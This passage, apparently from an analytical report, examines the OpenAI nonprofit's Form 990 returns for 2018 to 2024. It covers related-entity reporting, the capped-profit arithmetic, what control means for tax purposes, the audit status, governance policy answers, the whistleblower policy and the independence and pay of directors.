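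The nonprofit governed this partnership through the general partner, OpenAI GP LLC, which it wholly owned. It also had a claim on the profits because it held "a limited partnership interest in OpenAI LP", according to the program description in the 2022 return, which the website Impala reprints.

OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption indicated no plans for joint ventures with for-profit organizations and stated that the nonprofit intended to keep any intellectual property it developed, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. A charity may change its plans, but Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, said it must report the change on its annual returns, which OpenAI has done.

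But the returns contain little about what the charity gave up. On Schedule O for 2020, OpenAI wrote that it had "contributed assets to OpenAI, LP", without listing the assets or stating their value. It answered "No" when asked whether it had made a capital contribution to a related organization that year, so it presumably contributed them in 2019. The 2020 return doesn't show whether the assets included the intellectual property that the charity had meant to keep.

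The charity's liabilities fell from roughly $24 million at the end of 2018 to $267,941 a year later, which gives a rough idea of how much changed in 2019. The 2018 figure is an estimate based on contributions of about $50 million and Siviq's calculation that liabilities were 0.48 times the year's revenue. The charity may have repaid some of the debt, and the partnership may have taken over the rest.

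In its 2020 return, OpenAI also stated that the partnership agreement had to put exempt purposes ahead of maximizing the other participants' profits, and that the charity prevented the partnership from doing anything that would jeopardize the charity's tax exemption. OpenAI repeated both points for 2021. For 2024, it kept the first point but replaced the second with a statement that, under the structure it had set up, the subsidiaries' activities would not count as the charity's own. The new statement describes a way to protect the charity's tax status whatever the business does, rather than a limit on what the business can do. The companies' agreements may still contain the old limit.

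OpenAI also shortened its description of the companies' legal duty. In the 2022 return, it wrote that its related organizations were legally bound to pursue the nonprofit's mission, "unencumbered by profit incentives". The 2024 return still includes the duty but omits the quoted phrase.

### Revenue without the business

The nonprofit's revenue fell by more than 99.9 percent between 2019 and 2021, and it has not come close to the 2019 figure since.

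| Year | Total revenue | Contributions | Total expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $31,932,729 | $33,580,000 | $3,332,917 |
| 2020 | $3,481,784 | $2,661,461 | $12,990,543 |
| 2021 | $11,728 | $3,066 | $1,389,564 |
| 2022 | $44,485 | $1,611 | $1,294,149 |
| 2023 | $5,363,248 | $5,023,159 | $2,866,846 |
| 2024 | $691,271 | $4,433 | $7,775,308 |

OpenAI's revenue for 2019 is lower than its contributions because it reported "other revenue" of minus $1,647,271, meaning that losses or costs on that line exceeded income. The charity probably handed over its assets in the same year, but the summary figures don't show whether the transfer is connected to the negative figure.

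Readers can learn almost nothing about the laboratory's performance from the nonprofit's revenue series. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, when the nonprofit's revenue was $44,485, nearly all of it investment income. In September 2024 the New York Times reported that OpenAI expected sales of about $3.7 billion that year, more than 5,000 times the nonprofit's revenue for 2024. The nonprofit's revenue fell by 87 percent that year because contributions dropped from about $5 million in 2023 to hardly any in 2024.

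Adding the two sets of figures together would not produce consolidated accounts, which treat a nonprofit and its subsidiaries as one business, count each sale to an outsider once and leave out payments within the group. Form 990 covers only the nonprofit, and for 2024 OpenAI reported no partnership income, dividends, royalties or rent from the companies.

The description of the charity's programs can mislead a reader who compares it with the spending listed beside it. For 2020, OpenAI listed the language model GPT-3 among the achievements made "through its control of" the partnership, and it reported $614,861 of program spending apart from grants. For 2022, the list included ChatGPT, the image generator DALL·E 2 and the speech recognition system Whisper, and OpenAI reported $543,998 of such spending. The phrase about control makes the claims of achievement defensible, but the cost of building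 these systems was in the partnership's accounts.

### What the partnership paid back

For two of these years, Schedule R also reports the amounts of transactions between the charity and the partnership. The 2021 figures come from OpenAI's *Related Organizations and Unrelated Partnerships* (2022), the Schedule R it filed in November 2022.

| Dealings with OpenAI LP | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared facilities, equipment and other assets | $3,195,448 | $3,593,788 |
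| Shared paid employees | $691,685 | $211,009 |
| Reimbursement from the partnership | $3,887,133 | $228,827 |
| Assets sold to the partnership | $208,690 | none |

The 2020 reimbursement is exactly the sum of the two lines above it. It is larger than the charity's total revenue that year, so the charity can't have counted it as revenue and must have subtracted it from expenses, as it probably did with wages in 2019.

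Subtracting the reimbursement from expenses makes the charity look smaller than it was. It reported expenses of $2,740,538 for 2020, excluding grants. If it subtracted the whole reimbursement, its running costs before reimbursement were about $6.6 million, and the partnership covered 59 percent of them.

In 2021 the reimbursement was only $17,818 more than the cost of shared staff, although the amount for shared facilities had gone up. Most likely, the partnership had begun to pay for the premises itself, but this is a guess because Schedule R doesn't show who provided the facilities and who used them.

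In 2020, the charity sold assets for $208,690 and recorded the entire amount as a gain, which means the assets had no remaining value on its books. OpenAI reported that it had sold them at fair market value but did not describe them.

### Schedule R for 2024

OpenAI's 2020 and 2021 returns listed three related companies: OpenAI GP LLC, OpenAI LP and OpenAI LLC, which is taxed as a corporation. By 2024 the list had grown to thirteen companies and no longer included OpenAI LP.

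The one disregarded entity is still OpenAI GP LLC. The three partnerships are OpenAI Holdings LLC, Aestas LLC and one listed as "OpenAI Global LLC & Disregarded SMLLC". The "Disregarded SMLLC" is a single-member company that tax law treats as part of OpenAI Global, and OpenAI does not name it. The nine corporations are OpenAI LLC, OAI Corporation, OpenAI International Inc and six foreign companies, in Ireland, Singapore, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and Canada. The Canadian company is Summerlight Technologies Ltd.

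The table shows what OpenAI entered in the columns that follow the names and addresses. A dash means the form has no field for that information.

| Column | Disregarded entity | Three partnerships | Nine corporations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary activity | Research and Technology | Research and Technology | Research and Technology |
| Legal domicile | California | California | Three in California, six abroad |
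| Direct controlling entity | OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI GP LLC | OpenAI GP LLC for one, OpenAI Holdings for one, OpenAI LLC for seven |
| Type of entity | – | – | C corporation |
| Main type of income | – | Blank | – |
| Income, or the nonprofit's share of it | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| Year-end assets, or the nonprofit's share of them | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| Allocations out of proportion to investment | – | No | – |
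| Unrelated business income on the partner's tax statement | – | Blank | – |
| General or managing partner | – | Yes | – |
| Percentage ownership | – | Blank | Blank |
| Controlled entity under section 512(b)(13) | – | – | No |

The completed columns show little beyond who controls whom. Because all thirteen companies are listed with the same activity, a reader can't tell which one employs the researchers, sells ChatGPT or owns the models. The domiciles are also doubtful. OpenAI listed OpenAI LLC's domicile as Delaware in 2020 and 2021 but as California in 2024, under the same taxpayer number. The company may have moved its registration, or the preparer may have entered the state of its office.

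The blanks are more serious. They could mean zero, or that OpenAI did not answer. Zero is plausible for income but not for every ownership percentage, because OpenAI states in a note to the same schedule that the nonprofit "has a small investment interest in the capped-profit entities". OpenAI should therefore have entered at least one percentage.

OpenAI also stopped giving amounts for dealings between the nonprofit and the companies. For 2024 it answered "Yes" to receiving services from related organizations, sharing facilities or other assets with them and being reimbursed by them, but entered no figures. This does not appear to have broken a rule, because the checklist in Part IV of the form directs filers to complete the table of amounts only if they have had dealings with a controlled entity, as defined in section 512(b)(13), or have transferred something to a related exempt organization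 that isn't a charity. OpenAI answered "No" on both points in 2020 as well but still completed the table, so the earlier figures seem to have been voluntary.

One sentence elsewhere in the 2024 return suggests that nobody read it closely. For 2022, OpenAI described the nonprofit as "the governing body for all of OpenAI". For 2024, the phrase became "the governing body for all of OpenAI Foundation", which makes the nonprofit its own governing body. Somebody probably replaced the old name with the new one throughout the text. Altman signed the return twenty days after the name change.

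### A small interest and a claim on the largest profits

In its 2024 return, OpenAI described the capped-profit structure most fully in the note to Schedule R. The nonprofit received its interest in exchange for its "initial contribution of assets", and it was entitled to all profits above the caps on investors and employees. OpenAI did not state the caps or how much investors had put in, so readers could not calculate from the return when the nonprofit would start to receive money.

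A simplified example shows how the nonprofit's share depended on the size of the profits. Let C be the most that all investors and employees together can take, and P the total profit that the companies ever pay out. Leaving aside the small investment interest, the nonprofit gets nothing until P exceeds C. After that its share of the total is:

(P − C) / P

Suppose the caps total $100 billion. If the companies pay out $50 billion, the nonprofit receives nothing. If they pay out $150 billion, it receives a third, and if they pay out $300 billion, it receives two thirds. The nonprofit receives more than half once the payout exceeds twice the caps.

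This makes the ownership column hard to complete, because no single percentage describes the nonprofit's position. OpenAI could have explained this in the note, along with the caps and the size of the small interest.

The example also helps explain why the nonprofit "was not allocated any income or loss" in 2024. According to the New York Times, OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion that year. A partner whose main right is to profits above a distant cap would normally have no share in such a loss. A corporation placed between the nonprofit and the business would also keep the business's results off the nonprofit's return, because a corporation's results don't pass to its owners. OAI Corporation, which sits under OpenAI Holdings, may serve this purpose, but Schedule R doesn't show what it owns.

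OpenAI's answer on allocations is harder to accept. It answered "No" for all three partnerships, but the IRS's instructions for Schedule R require a "Yes" if the filer's right to distributions was out of proportion to its investment at any time in the year. The nonprofit had a small investment and a right to everything above the caps, which looks like a clear case for "Yes". OpenAI might argue that the right was worth nothing at 2024's level of profit, but the instruction covers rights to distributions as well as income actually allocated.

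This description was out of date by the time the public could read it. The October 2025 restructuring ended the caps and replaced the nonprofit's right to the profits above them with ordinary shares. The return correctly describes 2024, but Altman signed it after the restructuring, and it lists only one change to the nonprofit's governing documents, the new name.

### Two meanings of control

In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) described itself as "overseen and controlled by that nonprofit". Six months later, the nonprofit answered "No" on its 2024 return to the question of whether it had a controlled entity. Both statements can be true because the form uses a narrower definition of control.

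The IRS counts management rights as well as ownership when deciding which organizations are related. A charity controls a partnership if it owns more than half of the profits or capital, or if it is one of three or fewer general partners or managing members, even if it owns almost nothing. Control also passes down a chain, so a charity that controls a partnership also controls a corporation in which that partnership owns most of the stock. OpenAI reported that the nonprofit was the general or managing partner of all three partnerships, which is enough to make them related.

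Section 512(b)(13) defines control by ownership alone. A charity controls a partnership if it owns more than half of the profits or capital, and a corporation if it owns more than half of the stock, by votes or by value. The rule exists to protect tax revenue. Without it, a business could pay rent, interest or royalties to a charity that owns it and deduct the payments from its taxable profit, while the charity received the money untaxed. Ownership matters because an owner gains from such an arrangement in a way that a mere manager does not.

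A "No" under section 512(b)(13) therefore means that, by OpenAI's reckoning, the nonprofit owned no more than half of any of the companies. It is not an admission that the nonprofit had lost control of OpenAI. For the partnerships, the answer depends on how one measures the nonprofit's share of profits, because that share changes with the size of the profits. It was close to zero at 2024 profits, but under the same contract it would have been over half if profits had been more than twice the caps, and the partnerships would then have been controlled entities.

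OpenAI LLC is the hardest company to fit into this account. OpenAI named the partnership OpenAI LP as OpenAI LLC's direct controlling entity for 2020 and 2021, and OpenAI GP LLC for 2024. Tax law treats anything OpenAI GP LLC owns as the nonprofit's own property. So if OpenAI GP LLC held more than half of the votes or value in OpenAI LLC, the nonprofit had a controlled entity and should have answered "Yes".

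The answers are consistent only if OpenAI GP LLC managed OpenAI LLC without owning most of it, which is possible because a limited liability company can have a manager who is not an owner. Seven of the other corporations are under OpenAI LLC, so their place in the structure also depends on whether OpenAI GP LLC owned most of it. An ownership percentage for OpenAI LLC would have settled that question.

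OpenAI answered "No" for 2024 when asked whether the nonprofit shared paid employees with related organizations, but its secretary and treasurer, Chris Clark, split his week between the nonprofit and related organizations, and both paid him. The split was the same in 2020, when OpenAI answered "Yes". The preparer may have counted Clark's time under services from related organizations instead, but by the plain meaning of the question, the answer should be "Yes".

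### Who checked the accounts

For 2020, OpenAI reported that an independent accountant had audited consolidated financial statements that included the nonprofit. The data fields Civic Intelligence reproduces from that return show the same answer. For 2024, OpenAI reported that an accountant had compiled or reviewed the nonprofit's statements but that no one had audited them, either separately or as part of a group.

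These services differ greatly in the problems they can catch. In a compilation, the accountant arranges management's figures into statements and gives no assurance that they are right. In a review, the accountant also asks questions and looks for figures that don't make sense. An auditor tests the figures against evidence such as bank confirmations and contracts, and gives an opinion on the statements. The form has a single question for compilations and reviews, so a "Yes" could mean either.

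The nonprofit's low revenue may explain why it went without an audit. California requires audits of charities with revenue of $2 million or more, and the nonprofit's 2024 revenue was about a third of that. Only the charity's own revenue counts toward the threshold, not the billions of dollars in sales by its related companies.

Although the return reports no audit, OpenAI's business had audited accounts for 2024 and 2025, which leaked in June 2026. The question on the form is only about statements that include the filer, so the "No" is compatible with the 2024 accounts if the audit covered the for-profit companies but not the nonprofit above them.

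For 2024, the public could therefore read the charity's return, which no audit supported, while the business's audited figures stayed private until somebody leaked them. Consolidated statements like those OpenAI reported for 2020 would have combined the two sets of figures. But only charities that run hospitals must say on the form whether they have attached their audited statements, so even the 2020 return shows that an audit took place but not what the auditors found.

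## Governance policies: the answers and the documents WIRED asked for

For years, OpenAI said on line 19 of its Form 990 that its governing documents (such as its bylaws), conflict-of-interest policy and financial statements were available on request. In December 2023, the magazine WIRED asked for them.

### WIRED's request

Paresh Dave (2024) reported in WIRED's *OpenAI Quietly Scrapped a Promise to Disclose Key Documents to the Public* that OpenAI refused to provide its governing documents and conflict-of-interest policy. It sent only a financial statement that left out most of its operations. A spokesperson said that OpenAI's policy had changed and that since 2022 it had followed what it called industry standards, still giving out financial statements but keeping other internal documents private.

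WIRED requested the documents a month after the board dismissed Altman and then took him back. The bylaws would have shown how directors could be removed and replaced, and the conflict-of-interest policy would have shown what Altman had to tell the board about his outside investments.

WIRED also asked OpenResearch and UBI Charitable, two nonprofits that OpenAI had funded, for their documents, and both declined. Neither sells AI products, so AI industry standards don't explain their refusals.

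### What OpenAI wrote on line 19

OpenAI used the same four words on line 19 from at least its 2018 return to its 2022 return. In the 2018 return, they appear in the *Supplemental Information to Form 990 or 990-EZ*.

| Return | Signed or filed | Answer on line 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | November 2019 | "Documents available upon request" |
| 2020 | November 2021 | The same |
| 2021 | November 2022 | The same |
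| 2022 | Due by 15 November 2023 | The same |
| 2023 | 13 November 2024 | "No documents available to the public except as required by law" |
| 2024 | 17 November 2025 | The same as for 2023 |

WIRED's headline calls the earlier answer a promise, which is slightly too strong. Line 19 covers what the charity did during the tax year, so a truthful answer for 2021 did not oblige OpenAI to hand over anything in 2023. Federal tax law generally did not oblige it to either.

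The 2022 return is harder to defend. If OpenAI stopped giving out internal documents in 2022, as its spokesperson said, it should not have written that they were available that year. The preparer probably copied the line from the previous year's return. OpenAI corrected it in the 2023 return, ten months after WIRED published its article.

The phrase "except as required by law" may cover OpenAI's audited financial statements. A charity large enough to need an audit under California law must also make the audited statements available to the public in the same way as its Form 990. The nonprofit's 2023 revenue was above the $2 million threshold. OpenAI reported that the nonprofit had no separate audit that year but was included in audited consolidated statements, so those statements appear to have been open to the public.

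The bylaws would also explain an apparent inconsistency in the returns. For 2020, OpenAI said that the nonprofit had no members and that nobody outside the board could appoint directors or approve its decisions. For 2023, it said that there were members, who elect the directors and approve changes to the governing documents and some large transactions. It said these members are the directors. Yet it reported no significant change to its governing documents since the previous return. OpenAI may have had the same bylaws throughout and read the question differently, or it may have failed to report a change. The practical difference is small if the members and directors are always the same people, but an outsider can't tell from the returns which rules applied in November 2023.

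### The policy answers

The table sets the Section B answers in OpenAI's *Form 990* for 2020 beside those for 2023 and 2024.

| Question | 2020 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local chapters, branches or affiliates | No | No | No |
| Full copy of the return to every director before filing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Written conflict-of-interest policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly disclosure of interests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
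| Regular monitoring and enforcement of the conflict policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Written whistleblower policy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Written document retention and destruction policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent process for the chief executive's pay | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent process for other officers' pay | Yes | No | No |
| Joint venture with a taxable entity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Written policy or procedure for joint ventures | No | Yes | Yes |

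The retention policy was fairly new in 2020. OpenAI had 113 employees in 2018, and Siviq's copy of that year's data shows a "No" on the line for this policy. Filers don't have to explain their answer, so the returns don't show how long OpenAI keeps emails, board papers or research records.

**Conflicts of interest.** OpenAI kept answering "Yes" to all three questions on conflicts, but its explanations on Schedule O changed a great deal. For 2018, it wrote that its chief operating officer reminded directors and officers of the policy once a year and answered their questions. From 2021 to 2023, the secretary did this. Chris Clark held both posts, so the person explaining the policy to his colleagues was an officer it covered. OpenAI described these yearly reminders, which don't themselves enforce anything, as how it "regularly and consistently" enforced the policy.

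The 2024 entry is more substantial. Directors and officers must disclose potential conflicts, and each year they must fill in a disclosure form and confirm that they are complying with the policy. The board's audit committee oversees the process. OpenAI announced in March 2024 that it would strengthen its conflict policy, so the new text probably reflects a real change, which appeared in the return twenty months later.

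The IRS also asks filers to explain any restrictions on a person with a conflict, such as having to leave the room during a vote. OpenAI doesn't mention any. Readers know that Altman had to complete a form about his interests, but not what happened if the board discussed a deal with a company he had invested in.

**Setting pay.** OpenAI reported that a committee of disinterested directors made its pay decisions from 2018 to 2022. A "Yes" to the question about setting pay is right only if that committee kept records. But for 2020, OpenAI answered "No" to whether it had documented the meetings of every committee with authority to act for the board. The two answers can both be right if the pay committee only advised the full board, or if it kept records and another committee did not.

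OpenAI explained its 2024 "Yes" by stating that a compensation committee approved Altman's pay "in a prior year". If that year was 2023, it is hard to see why OpenAI answered "No" for 2023. If it was earlier, Adam D'Angelo is the only independent director on the 2024 board who could have taken part, because the others joined later. OpenAI mentioned data on comparable jobs until 2022 but no longer does. It wrote that a related organization set Clark's pay by its "standard compensation practices", which explains the "No" for other officers.

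**Joint ventures.** The final question in Section B is whether the charity followed "a written policy or procedure" that required it to evaluate its joint ventures under tax law and protect its exempt status. OpenAI answered "Yes" for 2023 and 2024, but wrote in Schedule O that it "does not have a written joint venture policy".

Instead, it pointed to its other safeguards, such as its control of the subsidiaries and the priority their governing documents give to exempt purposes.

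The question is about a procedure for evaluating ventures. OpenAI could argue that some of these safeguards are in writing because they appear in the subsidiaries' governing documents, but a clause in a subsidiary's agreement is the result of such an evaluation. OpenAI's filing for 2020 also counts against that argument. OpenAI answered "No" that year, with an explanation, reproduced by Civic Intelligence, that likewise admits there was no written policy and begins the same account of "extensive steps".

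The opposite answers matter because anyone who uses the answers in the IRS's structured data without reading the explanations will count OpenAI among the charities with a written joint venture policy.

The mismatch also shows the limits of internal review. For 2018, a finance committee of the board approved the return. For 2021, OpenAI wrote that the secretary would present the return to "the board or their designee", and for 2022 it wrote that the full board had reviewed and approved it. Since the 2023 return, an audit committee made up only of independent directors has reviewed and approved the return before every director receives a copy. On paper, this is the most demanding of the four processes, but the mismatch still passed review two years in a row.

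### The whistleblower policy and the exit agreements

OpenAI reported no whistleblower policy for 2020. In its 2022 return, it wrote that one "will be adopted as part of an overall governance update". For 2023, it reported that it had one.

A "Yes" for 2023 requires a policy in place by 31 December of that year. The 2022 return has an extension form attached, so OpenAI most likely filed it between May and November 2023, when the policy was still a plan. If all the answers are correct, the board adopted the policy within a few months after that filing, perhaps during the weeks around Altman's dismissal.

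The preparer may also have described OpenAI's policies as they stood in November 2024, when Altman signed the 2023 return. OpenAI had already announced a whistleblower hotline that March and published a policy in October. The form doesn't require the date of adoption, so it's unclear from the return whether this happened.

Reports about OpenAI's exit agreements offer a way to check the "Yes" against the company's practice. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements that barred them for life from criticizing the company or mentioning that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing vested equity. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should not have been there. OpenAI then released former employees from the ban on criticism.

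In July the Washington Post reported on a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator. Whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to give up their right to federal whistleblower rewards and to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the ban on criticism from its departure process.

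These reports don't prove that the "Yes" was false. The IRS instructions describe a whistleblower policy as one that encourages staff to report illegal practices or breaches of the organization's own policies, protects them from retaliation and identifies whom they should tell. A company can have such a policy and still forbid former employees to criticize it publicly. An employee may think a new model is dangerous without having seen anyone break a law or an internal rule, and a policy that meets the IRS description doesn't have to cover that concern.

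The answer also applies only to the nonprofit, which by then had hardly any employees. Almost everyone who signed an exit agreement had worked for the companies. A charity doesn't have to report on the form whether its policies cover its subsidiaries, so OpenAI could have answered truthfully even if the policy covered no researchers.

If the allegations to the regulator were accurate, though, staff had good reason to stay silent whatever the policy on reporting channels said. Speaking out would have put their equity at risk, and nothing in the return indicated that.

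### What the policy contained

OpenAI eventually published the policy itself, which shows how much a "Yes" on Form 990 can cover. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), assesses two versions of the policy. AIWI is a nonprofit project that supports AI employees who want to raise concerns and campaigns for companies to publish their policies. It discussed its findings with OpenAI, which said it was already revising the policy.

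The October 2024 version was three pages long and was the first whistleblowing policy that any leading AI company had made public. AIWI credited it with an anonymous two-way channel, an explicit ban on retaliation, coverage of contractors and a clear reference to federal authorities. But AIWI also found seven serious weaknesses. The legal team, whose main duty is to protect the company, controlled the process. Nobody independent oversaw it, and OpenAI did not commit to telling whistleblowers what happened to their reports. The policy also left unclear what would trigger an independent investigation and who could learn a whistleblower's identity.

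The later version is thirteen pages long. It makes AI safety concerns a separate category, with examples such as unsafe model outputs and violations of OpenAI's framework for handling dangerous capabilities. OpenAI now commits to acknowledging a report within two business days and giving an update within 30 days. It also checks back 30 to 45 days after closing a case of retaliation, discrimination or harassment. AIWI counted eight of its thirteen recommendations as at least partly addressed, including three of the five it considered critical.

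AIWI still found no route of appeal and no commitment to report regularly to the board on how the system was working. It also doubted that the promise of no retaliation gave employees any protection they could enforce in court beyond existing law. A company's internal policy generally creates no legal rights unless it explicitly says so, and standard US employment contracts often disclaim such rights. AIWI called its assessment preliminary and based it on the policy's text alone, so the assessment doesn't show how OpenAI handles actual reports.

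The three-page policy and the thirteen-page one would get the same answer on Form 990. Line 19 doesn't cover whistleblower policies, so OpenAI could publish its whistleblower policy in 2024 and still correctly report that it made no documents public that year beyond those the law requires.

### Do the answers predict anything?

The IRS added most of these questions when it redesigned the form for 2008, which gave researchers comparable governance data on thousands of charities. *The Effect of Nonprofit Governance on Donations* (Harris, Petrovits and Yetman, 2015) used this data and found that charities reporting better governance generally received more in donations.

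This doesn't show that adopting a policy brings in money. Capable managers may both write policies and raise funds well, and many donors never look at a tax return. The result also has little bearing on OpenAI, whose nonprofit received hardly any donations in 2024. Investors in the companies finance the laboratory, and they can demand information that the public can't.

*Why Bad Things Happen to Good Organizations* (2017), by the same three researchers, examines theft and other misuse of charities' assets. Charities must report on Part VI whether they learned of a significant diversion of assets during the year. Diversions were less likely at charities that were audited, were monitored by lenders or government funders, and managed themselves instead of hiring an outside company.

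By those measures, the OpenAI nonprofit had few safeguards in 2024. It kept management in-house, but it reported no audit, no government grants and no outstanding loans from outside lenders. It reported no diversion for 2020, 2023 or 2024. However, the research counts only diversions that charities report on the form, and a charity that looks harder for theft will find more of it. OpenAI's critics also worry less about embezzlement from the nonprofit's $14.7 million than about whether the board controls the companies and whether insiders profit from them, which a study of diversions can't show.

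In *Controlling for Corporate Governance in Nonprofit Research* (2020), Boland, Harris and colleagues later developed governance measures from Form 990 answers for other researchers to use. These measures depend on the answers being accurate. One charity's mistaken "Yes" on joint ventures makes little difference in a sample of thousands but matters a great deal to someone studying that charity.

Most evidence of misreporting on Form 990 concerns money. *Expense Misreporting in Nonprofit Organizations* (Krishnan, Yetman and Yetman, 2006) examined the many charities that reported spending nothing on fundraising and concluded that at least some of those zeros were wrong. OpenAI reported no fundraising expenses for 2018, when it received $49.9 million in contributions. Its founders may have raised the money through personal contacts, but the zero is accurate only if no employee spent significant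 paid time on fundraising.

Researchers need to see a policy to check a "Yes" answer about it on Form 990, whereas they can check an expense figure against audited accounts. OpenAI refused to give WIRED its conflict-of-interest policy, among other documents.

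## Are the directors independent? Board pay and outside business

Without the conflict-of-interest policy, readers who want to know whether OpenAI's directors have competing interests must rely mainly on three parts of the return: the number of independent directors, a question about ties among directors and officers, and a set of questions about deals with insiders. For 2024, OpenAI counted eight of its nine directors as independent, presumably all but Altman, and answered "No" to all the questions.

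### The form's test

OpenAI could not choose its own definition of independence. Under the IRS's *Form 990 Part VI*, a page of guidance for filers, every charity must use the four-part test in the instructions, even if state law or its own conflict policy defines the word differently. According to the IRS instructions, a voting director is independent only if all four of these conditions held throughout the tax year:

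1. The director received no pay as an officer or employee of the charity or a related organization. Nor did an outside party pay the director for work for either of them, if that pay belongs in Part VII.
2. The director received no more than $10,000 from the charity and related organizations together as an independent contractor. Reasonable pay for serving on the board doesn't count toward this limit.
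3. Neither the director nor a family member took part in a transaction with the charity that belongs on Schedule L, the schedule for deals with insiders.
4. Neither the director nor a family member took part in a transaction with a related organization that would belong on Schedule L if that organization had to file one.

This wording comes from the 2025 edition, but *Independent Voting Members of the Board*, a February 2025 guide from Nonprofit Accounting Basics, sets out the same test, so the test applied when OpenAI prepared its 2024 return.

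A director can give the charity any amount of money and still count as independent. Owning shares in a related company does not disqualify a director either, because none of the four conditions covers ownership by itself. OpenAI once had a stricter rule. When it announced its capped-profit partnership in 2019, it said that only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the partnership at one time, and that those directors could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

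OpenAI also uses "independent" more loosely in its 2024 return, where it reports forming an "independent Safety and Security Committee" in May 2024. Altman was on the committee when it began and left in September. Form 990 has no test for whether a committee is independent, so OpenAI was free to call this one independent.

### Nearly a million dollars in directors' fees

The eight outside directors received $971,226 in 2024. All of it came from related organizations.

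| Director | Pay from the charity | Pay from related organizations |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Summers | $0 | $143,702 |
| Adam D'Angelo | $0 | $140,000 |
| Susan Desmond-Hellmann | $0 | $140,000 |
| Bret Taylor | $0 | $140,000 |
| Nicole Seligman | $0 | $127,500 |
| Fidji Simo | $0 | $127,500 |
| Paul Nakasone | $0 | $99,030 |
| Zico Kolter | $0 | $53,494 |
| Total | $0 | $971,226 |

Nakasone and Kolter joined the board in June and August, which probably explains their lower pay.

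Directors can receive these fees and still count as independent because the $10,000 limit excludes reasonable pay for board service, whichever organization in the group provides it. OpenAI estimated that each outside director worked five hours a week for the charity and none for related organizations, which suggests that the fees were for sitting on the charity's board. Fees for separate consulting work at one of the companies would have counted toward the limit. Taylor chaired the board, but the IRS lets a paid chair remain independent if the chair does only board and committee work.

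The word "reasonable" leaves room for argument. For a director who served all year, $140,000 comes to:

$140,000 ÷ (5 hours × 52 weeks) = $538 an hour

Most charities pay their directors nothing, while large listed companies typically pay theirs more than OpenAI did. The right comparison depends on whether the job is more like overseeing a charity with one employee or one of the world's most valuable private companies. The return doesn't show who set the fees, because the question about how a charity sets pay covers only its chief executive, other officers and key employees.

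A critic could still object that the directors were paid by the companies they oversaw, when their main task was to make those companies serve the charity's mission, if necessary at the expense of profit. A director who might have to halt a product or dismiss the chief executive risked losing a comfortable fee by opposing the business.

The arrangement also has a practical defense. The fees were larger than the charity's revenue of $691,271 and almost six times its running costs of $164,975, so having the companies pay them left more money for grants. The board also controlled the companies, which made it hard for executives to cut off a troublesome director's pay. Several of the eight had been senior executives elsewhere, so $140,000 was probably a small part of their income. Their investments and own businesses could matter much more to them than the fees.

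The count was also out of date when the public first saw it, because Simo had joined OpenAI as a senior executive by the time Altman signed the return in November 2025. The entry covers only 2024, so this doesn't make it wrong.

### What Schedule L covers

The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule L (Form 990)* (2023) define the insiders whose dealings a charity must report. These insiders include the officers and directors listed in Part VII, the charity's founders, its large donors, the families of all these people, and any company in which such people together own more than 35 percent. A draft of the next edition, the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule L (Form 990)* (2025), keeps the rules on families and companies.

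| Dealing between the charity and an insider | Reporting threshold | OpenAI, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Excess benefit, where the insider received more than they gave | Any amount | No |
| Excess benefit in an earlier year that the charity had not reported | Any amount | No |
| Loan outstanding at year-end | Any amount | No |
| Grant or other assistance | Any amount | No |
| Business deal with a director, officer, founder or large donor | More than $100,000 in total, or $10,000 on one deal | No |
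| Business deal with a family member of one of them | The same, or more than $10,000 in pay to a director's or officer's relative | No |
| Business deal with a company they control | The same as for directors | No |

The limit on a single deal is $10,000 or 1 percent of the charity's revenue, whichever is greater. One percent of the OpenAI nonprofit's revenue was $6,913, so the $10,000 limit applied. A separate rule covers joint ventures in which the charity has invested at least $10,000 and the charity and the insider each hold more than 10 percent.

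The "No" answers on business deals reveal little, because the charity did hardly any business. Its largest expense apart from grants was $75,163 for accounting. Customers, suppliers and investors dealt with OpenAI's companies, and Schedule L generally covers only dealings with the charity that files it. The main exception is an excess benefit, which counts whether the charity provides it "directly or indirectly". If a company under the charity knowingly overpaid a director for something, the excess might count as such a benefit, but a fairly priced deal of any size would not.

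The question about grants also has a large exception, because the IRS excludes grants to other 501(c)(3) organizations. In 2024 the charity gave $950,000 to Carnegie Mellon University, where Kolter is a professor, and $518,000 to Harvard, where Summers was a professor. The two made up 19 percent of the year's grant money, and OpenAI correctly left them off Schedule L. The stated purpose of both was research on "superalignment", OpenAI's term for controlling AI systems much more capable than humans, and both universities are obvious candidates for such funding. The return doesn't give the grants' dates, so OpenAI may have chosen Carnegie Mellon before Kolter joined the board.

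The fourth condition of the independence test partly makes up for Schedule L's narrow scope. It requires the charity to consider a director's dealings with OpenAI's companies as if those companies filed Schedule L themselves. By counting eight directors as independent, OpenAI in effect reported that none of them had dealings with the companies that would need to be disclosed on such a filing. Readers can learn more about possible conflicts from that count than from all the "No" answers on Schedule L.

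But the 35 percent rule applies here too. Suppose a director owns 30 percent of a software firm that pays one of OpenAI's companies $50 million a year for access to its models, and no other insider owns any of the firm. That director would still count as independent because the firm falls below the 35 percent line, while a director who owned 36 percent of a firm that paid $101,000 would not be independent.

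The IRS is less clear about a director who runs a company without owning much of it. The IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements* includes dealings with a director's "affiliated entities" among those that must be reported, which could cover a company the director manages. One example in the Form 990 instructions also hints that being an officer of a firm might matter. However, the third and fourth conditions both depend on Schedule L, which normally counts companies as insiders based on ownership alone. A charity could reasonably conclude that a chief executive with a small stake passes the test.

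### The directors' outside businesses

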